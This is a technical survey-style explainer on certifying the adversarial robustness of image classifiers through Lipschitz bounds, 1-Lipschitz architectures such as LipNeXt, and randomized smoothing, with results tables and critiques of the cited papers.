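A classifier's margin and an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant together give a certified radius around an input, within which the predicted label provably stays the same. Once the bound is known, computing the radius takes one run of the network. Getting a radius large enough to be useful is difficult.

### From margin to radius

Suppose a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant K in Euclidean distance, and class A has the highest score for some input. If an attacker adds a perturbation of length d, the scores change by a vector v of length at most K · d. The label changes only if the score of some other class B reaches A's, so the gap between the two scores, initially at least the margin, must shrink to zero.

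The most efficient way to shrink it is to lower A's score and raise B's by the same amount s. This closes the gap by 2s, while the length of v is √(s² + s²) = √2 · s, so the gap closes by √2 times the length of v. Any other kind of change of the same length closes it by less. Lowering A's score alone, for example, closes the gap by exactly the length of v. A perturbation of length d can therefore close the gap by at most √2 · K · d, and the label cannot change if

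d < margin / (√2 · K).

Luo and colleagues prove the same result for other norms. In the ℓp norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞. K must be the Lipschitz constant for that norm. A two-class model with a single score needs no such factor, so in the earlier example a score of 0.04 and a constant of 2 gave a distance of 0.02.

With a margin of 1.5, the radius is 1.06 if K is 1 and about 0.0001 if K is 10,000. For AlexNet's product bound of 36 million, it would be about 0.00000003.

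The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Even an exact local Lipschitz constant does not always give an exact radius, although Luo and colleagues write that it does. For example, suppose a single-score model rises with slope 1/2 from 0 to 1 and with slope 5 from 1 to 2, and its label changes at 0. At the input 1, the score is 0.5 and the exact constant on the interval from 0 to 2 is 5, so the certified radius is 0.1. The label actually changes at a distance of 1. The radius is too small because the steep part of the function is on the side away from the boundary, and the formula does not account for direction. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which the score equals the signed distance from the boundary. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and the certified radius is exact.

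They also compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so a large margin is not evidence of stability without a bound on K. The margin fell by an average of about 146 per unit of distance, which means the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. A network designed to have a small constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

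### Certified robust accuracy

A certified radius applies to one input. To summarize a test set, researchers choose a radius ε and report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. A wrong answer counts as a failure even if its certified radius exceeds ε. At ε = 0, certified robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy.

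The quantity of real interest is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point within distance ε. Computing it exactly is generally infeasible for large networks. As Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The first inequality holds because every certified input is robust, though some robust inputs may have certificates that are too small. The second holds because an attack program searches for a perturbation that changes the label and may fail to find one that exists. If a model has 62 certified images out of 100 and an attack leaves 70 correct, its robust accuracy is between 62 and 70 percent. The eight images that remain correct under the attack but aren't certified are undecided. A stronger attack can lower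 the upper figure, and a tighter bound on K can raise the lower one. Both figures must use the same norm and the same ε.

The most common radius for this kind of certificate is 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker could change one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. The guarantee does not cover a slight rotation or a change in lighting, which usually moves an image much further in Euclidean distance.

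### Building networks with a constant of 1

A designer can limit a network's Lipschitz constant in advance instead of estimating it after training. In a 1-Lipschitz network, every layer has a constant of at most 1, so by the product bound the whole network does too. The choice of 1 is a convention, since multiplying the final scores by K changes the bound to K and leaves the certificates the same.

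The simplest way to constrain a layer is to divide its weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this can shrink signals unnecessarily. For example, diag(3, 1) becomes diag(1, 1/3), which preserves the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a third of its size. After several such layers, most differences between inputs nearly vanish and the margins become tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. This also prevents the misalignment between weight matrices that made the product bound so loose for ordinary networks.

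Training normally changes weights freely, so an orthogonal matrix would quickly stop being orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where they impose the constraint. Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty to the training loss that is zero only when WᵀW is the identity matrix. This pulls W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Most later methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always gives a matrix of spectral norm at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. For a 2 by 2 matrix it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. A third approach leaves out θ and changes the optimiser so that each update moves W from one orthogonal matrix to another.

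Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal because their full matrices are so large. One solution uses the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency. If each of these is orthogonal, the whole layer is too. Each layer must then compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even when the finished network is in use.

The activation functions also matter. ReLU has a constant of 1, but it replaces every negative number with zero, so two different inputs can become identical. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting (−1, 3) gives (3, −1), which has the same length. Sorting never moves two lists further apart, so GroupSort's constant is also 1. When each group has two numbers, researchers call it MinMax.

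### Whether such networks can express enough

Huster and colleagues objected in 2018 that networks with norm-limited layers and ReLU cannot represent even the absolute value |x|, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. The usual construction is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and its second layer adds the two results, which can stretch them by √2 again. Dividing both layers by √2 to satisfy the norm limit gives |x|/2, which halves the certified radius.

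GroupSort solves this particular problem. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil's group proved more generally that such networks can approximate any Lipschitz function. But their proof constrains the weights in the ℓ∞ norm, and it is unclear whether it extends to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use.

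Residual networks with ReLU can also be 1-Lipschitz and approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a compact set, as Murari and colleagues proved in 2025. These approximation theorems cover functions with one output. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which include most classifiers. One type of residual layer with ReLU computes x − 2θᵀReLU(θx + b)/‖θ‖². With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this becomes x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The addition rule for residual blocks would give only a bound of 3.

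In 2022, Béthune and colleagues gave a different reply to the claim that a Lipschitz constant of 1 in itself limits accuracy. Dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves every label unchanged, so any ordinary classifier with a finite constant has a 1-Lipschitz counterpart with exactly the same accuracy. The rescaled function is no more robust than the original, because its certified radii are the same. The argument also doesn't guarantee that training will find an accurate 1-Lipschitz function, which depends largely on the loss.

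### The loss temperature

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the softmax probability of the correct class is close to 1. A 1-Lipschitz network has difficulty reaching such probabilities because its margins are small. With two classes, a margin of 0.2 gives the correct class a probability of only 0.55. The loss therefore continues to fall as margins grow on images the network already classifies correctly, so training can enlarge those margins instead of correcting the images it gets wrong.

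Dividing the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax changes this balance. With τ = 0.05, the same margin of 0.2 becomes 4, which gives a probability of 0.98, so training concentrates on the remaining mistakes. Lowering the temperature therefore favours clean accuracy over large certified radii. Many losses also subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, so that the class has to win by more than the offset.

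Dividing the scores by τ multiplies their Lipschitz constant by 1/τ, so Chiron and colleagues omit the temperature and vary the constant instead. They trained otherwise similar networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of K. All numbers below are percentages.

| Constant K | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
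| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |

An unconstrained network reached 93.0 percent clean accuracy but only 0.3 percent under attack. Among the constrained networks, clean accuracy rose with K, while certified accuracy was highest at K = 4. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, and the network with K = 1 made too many mistakes to score high.

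The last two columns use different radii, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, but they still show how loose the certificate is at K = 128. The network classified 32.8 percent of the images correctly under attacks at a distance of 0.5, so it should classify at least that many correctly under attacks limited to 36/255, or about 0.14. The certificate covers only 0.8 percent at that smaller radius. Certifying an image there requires a margin of about 25.6 at this constant, but cross-entropy is already almost zero at a margin of 10, so raising the margin to 25.6 would barely reduce the loss.

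The LiST method sets K automatically, based on how well calibrated the network is. After each pass through the training data, the algorithm finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides K by that temperature. This lowers K if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, four starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to nearly the same final K, which was about 35 in the main experiment.

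That network had 86.6 percent clean accuracy and the best calibration of any method in the comparison. Its certified accuracy averaged 34.5 percent over three runs in the main results but was 25.8 percent in a separate experiment with the same training set size, so the figure is not very stable. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss gave 76.9 percent clean and 63.1 percent certified accuracy. This is close to the result for a fixed constant of 4, so the main benefits of LiST are better calibration and not having to search for K, rather than a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

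Calibrating a network after training cannot change its certificates. Chiron and colleagues show that dividing the trained network's scores by a temperature scales the margin and the Lipschitz constant equally, so the certified radius stays the same. Temperature affects robustness only during training, by changing what the network learns.

### LipNeXt and larger networks

Most 1-Lipschitz image classifiers have been small, with tens of millions of weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attribute this partly to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal. They scaled a less computationally intensive design to about two billion weights.

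LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions to pass information between neighbouring image positions. Each block multiplies the channels (the list of numbers at each position) by an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of the resulting channels one position up, down, left or right, and then undoes the multiplication. The shift preserves length because it only rearranges numbers. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered clean accuracy from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

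Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem is too general as stated, because on a row of three pixels the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves length. It holds for kernels that are small compared with the image, which are the ones that matter in practice. LipNeXt's guarantee requires only that shifts preserve length.

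The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying them by the exponential of a small update. Because the updates are small, the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. Errors still accumulate, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data. On eight graphics processors, a model with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. BRONet, an earlier network that uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million weights.

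Hu and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10, without additional training images:

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
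| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

The small LipNeXt is slightly ahead of BRONet at 36/255 with a similar number of weights. The large LipNeXt is better than the small one at 36/255 but worse at 108/255. AOL is best at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is much lower. Making LipNeXt even larger reduced certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images from a generative model helped, and a LipNeXt with 512 million weights then reached 92.7 percent clean accuracy and 81.7 percent certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 87.2 and 78.3 percent for BRONet.

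Closing the remaining gap with more data may take a very large training set. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about 5 percent to certified accuracy. If that pattern continued, each similar gain would require doubling the training set again.

ImageNet is harder for these networks. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1.

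| Network | Weights | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt leads BRONet with generated images by only half a percentage point, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights. LipNeXt did not use generated images here, so the comparison may understate what it can do. At a radius of 1, the improvement is much larger, from 14.2 to 22.4 percent, but the best model in the table still has no correct, certified answer for more than three quarters of the images.

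The scaling experiments suggest that width helps more than depth. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-block network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Making a network of fixed width four times as deep, from 32 blocks to 128, raised it only from 26.2 to 26.8 percent.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a function with a known Lipschitz constant from a classifier whose own constant may be huge or unknown. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

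Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a certain label to a noisy copy. p changes gradually as the original input moves, even if the base classifier's label changes abruptly. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input, for any base classifier.

For example, suppose a classifier takes one number as input and outputs label A above 0 and label B below 0. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an input x, the classifier outputs A with probability Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying Φ⁻¹ to this probability gives x/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ in place of the original jump at 0.

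Brau and colleagues use this property to derive the standard certificate for smoothing. If the top two labels have probabilities p_A and p_B, the radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64. The formula divides by 2 rather than √2 because the 1/σ bound applies to each class separately, so a perturbation might lower one class's value and raise the other's, both at the full rate. In the one-input example, the formula gives exactly x, the true distance to the boundary.

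The method treats the base classifier as a black box, so it also works with networks that have no useful Lipschitz bound. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit. Suppose the classifier labels every copy A and the evaluator wants 99.9 percent confidence. With 100 copies, the lower limit on p_A is 0.933, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.75. Using 10,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation, raises the limit to 0.9993, and roughly doubles the radius to 1.6.

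Hu and colleagues say that smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They say existing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1 percent, which they still consider too high for security-critical uses. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run per image, and its proof involves no sampling.

But smoothing can certify far more images. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined it with a model that removes noise from images and reported 71 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt's best ImageNet figure is 41.2 percent at a radius of 0.14. On this evidence, smoothing is the stronger method when an application has enough computing power and can accept a small chance of error. The deterministic approach makes more sense when a system has to respond quickly or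 cannot accept a false certificate caused by an unlucky sample.

### When the arithmetic breaks the proof

The theorem behind the margin certificate assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a program can certify a prediction that the theorem does not guarantee.

If rounding can change each computed score by up to e, the computed margin can be 2e too large at the original input, and rounding at the perturbed input can reduce the margin by another 2e. To guarantee the label the program outputs, the evaluator should subtract 4e from the margin before dividing by √2 · K. With K = 1, a margin of 0.05 and e = 0.01, the correction reduces the radius from 0.035 to 0.007. With this e, an image with a margin below 0.04 gets no certificate.

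The constant can also be wrong. A matrix designed to be orthogonal is only approximately orthogonal after a computer rounds its entries. If each of 100 matrices had a spectral norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's constant could be 1.105, and certified radii that assume a constant of 1 would be about 10 percent too large. Stopping power iteration early can also underestimate the norms. If it underestimates the norm of each of 30 layers by 1 percent, the radius comes out 35 percent too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early makes the radius too small, which is safe.

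They also describe a practical demonstration of the problem by Tobler, Syeda and Murray. While writing a certification program in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code, the three found exploitable flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a well-known method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the GloRo program certified 98.42 percent of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed.

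These problems weaken the contrast between "deterministic" and "probabilistic" guarantees. The proof for a 1-Lipschitz network has no sampling error, but the certificate is valid only if the program computes valid bounds. The concern also applies to LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic throughout training as well as in certification.

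### Segmentation and sets of labels

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius, but an attack must use a single perturbation for all of them. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use this to bound how many pixels an attack can change. They add up the squared radii, smallest first, until the total would exceed ε². Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and ε is 0.25. Certifying each pixel separately would protect only the last one. But the squared radii of the first three add up to 0.09, which exceeds the ε² of 0.0625, so an attack can change at most two pixels. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the scores of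 the permitted size. Computing it takes less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and in their tests the method was about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

A Lipschitz bound can also preserve the guarantee of conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The method scores how badly each possible label fits the input and keeps the labels that score below a threshold set on held-out examples. An attack can raise the correct label's score above the threshold. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses Lipschitz-bounded networks to limit this increase. If the score has Lipschitz constant 1 and the perturbation has length at most 0.1, the score can rise by at most 0.1, so raising a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 is enough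 to keep the guarantee. A higher threshold makes the sets larger and less informative, so a small constant matters here too. The 90 percent is an average over inputs, so the rate may be much lower for some kinds of image, whereas a margin certificate applies to each input separately.

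## Whether a smaller constant means a more robust model

In the margin certificate, a lower Lipschitz constant gives a larger certified radius if the margin stays the same. This partly supports the view that a lower constant means greater robustness, which people often assume. But margins differ between models, and a global constant may describe inputs that a model never receives. In experiments, measured constants separate ordinary networks from robustly trained ones fairly well, but they are poor at ranking the robustly trained ones. A network can also be so smooth that it ignores changes that alter the right answer.

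### Dividing by the margin

Suppose two binary classifiers each output a single score, so the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the model's Lipschitz constant. Model A has a constant of 2 and gives a typical input a score of 0.2. Model B has a constant of 10 and gives the same input a score of 5. A's constant is a fifth of B's, but its certified radius is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for B.

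Dividing the constant by the average margin can mislead, because a few large margins can offset many small ones. Suppose models A and B both have a constant of 1, and that A has a margin of 1 on each of four test inputs while B has margins of 0.1, 0.1, 3 and 3. B has the higher average, but at a radius of 0.5 A certifies all four inputs and B certifies two. An evaluator should therefore divide each input's margin by the constant and compare the distributions of the results.

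### Steep regions without data

Dividing by the margin does not help if the global constant comes from a region that contains no data. Suppose every input of one class is at 0 and every input of the other is at 2. One score function rises steadily from −1 at 0 to 1 at 2. Another stays at −1 until 0.999, rises to 1 at 1.001, and stays there. Both have the same margins on the data and change label at a distance of 1 from each data point. But the global constant is 1 for the gradual function and 1,000 for the steep one, so the global certificate gives the steep function a radius of only 0.001. Local constants reverse the ranking, because within 0.9 of either data point the steep function has a constant of 0 and the gradual one has a constant of 1.

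Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, study the "effective Lipschitz constant", which covers only the region in and around the data. They show that it lies between the largest gradient norm on the training data and the product bound. On ImageNet, these bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. Its product bound is already around 10²⁷ before training.

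They argue that the effective constant is close to the lower bound. In a small problem with two inputs and three classes, the largest gradient on the training data was 136 and the product bound was 389, while a dense search of a million points found a maximum of 144. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, and some training points were close enough to it that their gradients nearly reached the maximum. For an 18-layer network on ImageNet, they blended the 1,000 images with the largest gradients into a million new ones, which increased the gradients by less than a factor of two.

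The largest gradient near the data, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, is good evidence about inputs that resemble the training data. It is weaker evidence about the rest of image space, since blends of photographs cover very little of it, and a lower bound cannot certify robustness. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the bound on all of ImageNet takes almost as much work as training the network once, so they used a sample of 200,000 images for ResNet50. For comparing how two models behave on realistic inputs, though, it is still more useful than a product bound that is too large by dozens of orders of magnitude.

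### Measured constants and accuracy under attack

Of the work covered here, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* tests the link with robustness most directly. It compares ten networks per dataset. For each test image, a program searches within the attack radius for the altered image with the largest ratio of score change to ℓ∞ distance, where score change is the sum of the absolute changes in all class scores. The measured constant is the average of these ratios over the test set, so it estimates typical local steepness and is not a bound.

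The networks differ in their training. Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients, and locally linear regularization penalizes departures from a straight line near each image. Adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples. TRADES penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, with a weight β. Robust self-training (RST) minimizes a mixture of clean and robust error, with a weight λ. These are seven of the ten networks:

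| Training | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack (%) | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Restricted ImageNet: accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 0.0 | 32,229 | 7.9 |
| Locally linear regularization | 94.7 | 22.1 | 4,796 | 52.6 |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 21.3 | 887 | 62.1 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7 | 2,145 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5 | 288 | 82.3 |
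| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 39.6 | 452 | 79.2 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6 | 201 | 82.1 |

The ordinary networks have by far the largest constants and the lowest accuracy under attack. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a network with a smaller constant is always more accurate under attack. Across all ten networks, the correlation is 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on Restricted ImageNet. Among the seven that use adversarial training, RST or TRADES, it falls to 0.11 and 0.39. Seven networks are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop suggests that the constant mostly separates robust training methods from the others.

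On CIFAR-10, networks trained with gradient regularization and with TRADES (β = 1) have almost the same constant, but the TRADES network is about twice as accurate under attack. Their clean accuracies, 80.7 percent for gradient regularization and 85.0 percent for TRADES, are too close to explain the difference. A difference in margins, which the constant does not measure, probably explains it. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network's constant is more than twice as large as the gradient-regularized network's, but the TRADES network is still 18 percentage points more accurate under attack.

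Part of the overall correlation may come from the method. The attack and the measurement of the constant both use gradients, so a network with masked gradients would look smooth and robust even if it were neither. A second attack led to similar conclusions, which reduces this concern somewhat.

More recent evidence is limited. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their certified local bounds closely align with network robustness. The experiment by Chiron and colleagues in the previous section is a cleaner test because their networks were otherwise similar. Accuracy under attack was higher at a constant of 4 than at 1. Likewise, when β was raised from 3 to 6 for the small MNIST network in *A Closer Look*, its constant fell from 7.8 to 2.9 and its accuracy under attack fell from 96.7 to 93.7 percent.

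The data limit how small a useful constant can be. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* points out that a classifier with no training errors must be steep wherever two training points of different classes lie close together. *A Closer Look* found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, compared with attack radii of 0.1 and 0.031. In a dataset of house-number photographs, the minimum was 0.094 after three duplicate or very noisy images were removed.

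Because of these gaps, the paper concludes that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. Its proof uses a classifier that scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. If classes are at least 2r apart, the correct class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. Moving the input by up to r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the correct one. But the proof assumes that the classifier has access to the location of every possible member of each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) objects that training may not be able to find a robust classifier even when one exists and training easily finds an accurate one.

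*A Closer Look* also shows how hard robustness is to learn. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached about 93 percent accuracy under attack on the training images but only 43.5 percent on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, lowered the Lipschitz constant of the TRADES network with β = 6 from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised the network's accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 percent. With adversarial training, dropout raised the constant from 26.2 to 31.6 and barely changed accuracy under attack.

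### How training changes the constant

Training usually makes a network steeper. Khromov and Singh trained networks of different widths on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. In a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer, the largest gradient grew 63-fold during training and the product bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons per layer, the largest gradient grew 40-fold and the product bound grew 10-fold.

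One reason the Lipschitz constant grows during training is that cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, even on correctly classified examples, so the constant and the margins can increase together. Larger outputs are probably not the whole explanation, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which sets fixed targets for the outputs. An untrained network may have a small constant because it has not yet learned to distinguish the classes.

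Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), models the product bound during training as a random process, driven partly by differences between batches of training examples. It includes a proposition that the bound grows without limit near convergence, and analyses the effects of initialization, gradient noise, batch size and wrong labels. If the bound keeps growing, a comparison of two networks' bounds depends partly on when training stopped.

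Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The networks' Lipschitz constants rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training images, then fell as the networks became wider still. Test loss followed the same pattern, so in this experiment networks with smaller constants made better predictions. However, test loss was measured on unaltered images and is only indirect evidence about attacks.

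Experiments with wrong labels give a reason not to read too much into a small constant. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the largest gradient first rose, because the networks were memorizing arbitrary answers, then fell once the noise passed a level that depended on the network's size. If labels are completely random and a network cannot memorize them, it does best by giving every input the same output, which makes its Lipschitz constant 0.

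### The discrete modulus of continuity

Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose replacing the Lipschitz constant with a curve, the modulus of continuity. For a function f, the modulus ω(f, t) is the largest difference between its outputs for any two inputs at most t apart. The Lipschitz constant is the slope of the lowest straight line through the origin that never falls below this curve.

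The modulus of continuity is a curve that gives the largest difference in output between any two inputs at most t apart. It contains more information than the straight-line bound Lt given by a Lipschitz constant L. The function tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which limits the difference in output to 10 for two inputs 10 apart, but its outputs never differ by more than 2, so its curve levels off. The curve also exists for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, including some that have no Lipschitz constant. One example is √x between 0 and 1, whose curve is √t.

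The discrete version uses only pairs of inputs from a dataset. For each pair, a program computes the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs. For each value of t, it keeps the largest output distance among pairs whose inputs are at most t apart. This requires no access to the network's weights, so it works for any model.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The 1.55 million ImageNet images that Dölz and colleagues used form about 1.2 trillion pairs, so they compared images only within random batches. Batches of 1,000 left about 775 million pairs, and the computation took a little over seven hours. Leaving out pairs can lower the curve but cannot raise it. On MNIST, batches of 10 gave a Lipschitz estimate of 0.179, compared with 0.242 for all pairs.

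They compare a model's curve with the curve of the data, which uses the correct answers in place of the model's outputs. In classification, each correct answer is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so two different answers are √2 apart. The data curve is 0 up to the smallest distance between images of different classes, and √2 from there on. If a model's curve rises well before that distance, the model is too sensitive. If the curve stays near 0 beyond that distance, the model gives nearly the same output for the closest images of different classes. The data curve is a better target than the smallest possible constant because it penalizes both errors.

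In an experiment on Californian house prices, three-layer networks that predicted well had alignment scores of 0.69 to 0.74, where 1 means the two curves match exactly. Twenty-layer networks that had learned almost nothing scored between −0.6 and −1.3, and their estimated Lipschitz constants were about 10⁻⁷, compared with more than 5 for the good networks. Ranking by smallest constant alone would therefore have put the useless networks first. The MNIST results are harder to interpret because the reported accuracies are the same as those for Iris, a dataset of three flower species, and include 33 percent, which is chance level for three classes but not for ten digits.

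The method doesn't provide a certificate, because its curve is never above the true one and the true function may be steeper between the sampled points. Dölz and colleagues prove that the error at distance t is at most 3ω(f, r) if r is no larger than t and every point in the domain is within r/2 of a sample. This condition can't be met in practice for images, since placing every possible 784-pixel image within 0.25 of a sample would take at least 2⁷⁸⁴ samples, or about 10²³⁶. The error limit also depends on the true curve, which is unknown.

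In the published check against ECLipsE, a certified method, the new estimate is higher than ECLipsE's upper bound for four of nine house-price networks (5.22 versus 4.10 for one of them). Dölz and colleagues conclude that ECLipsE underestimates the constant, but a valid lower estimate cannot exceed a valid upper bound for the same function, so there must be an error in one of the computations or in how they were compared.

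They do not test the networks against attacks, and the curve as they compute it is unlikely to predict how the networks would perform under attack. In the image datasets in *A Closer Look*, images of different classes are several times further apart than a typical attack moves an image. Pairs of real images therefore provide little information about how a network behaves at the distances where attacks succeed. The method is more useful for detecting underfitting and overfitting than for measuring adversarial robustness.

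### When a model is too smooth

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied changes to an image that alter the right answer but not the network's output. They built an invertible network, which can reconstruct an image exactly from its final layer. Part of that layer holds the 1,000 ImageNet class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They took the scores from one image and the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures mostly looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first.

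The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5 percent, similar to that of a standard 18-layer network. A separate search found images with nearly matching scores for an ordinary 152-layer network, so the effect is not limited to invertible networks. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it partly to cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to pick the right class but not for using all that is relevant.

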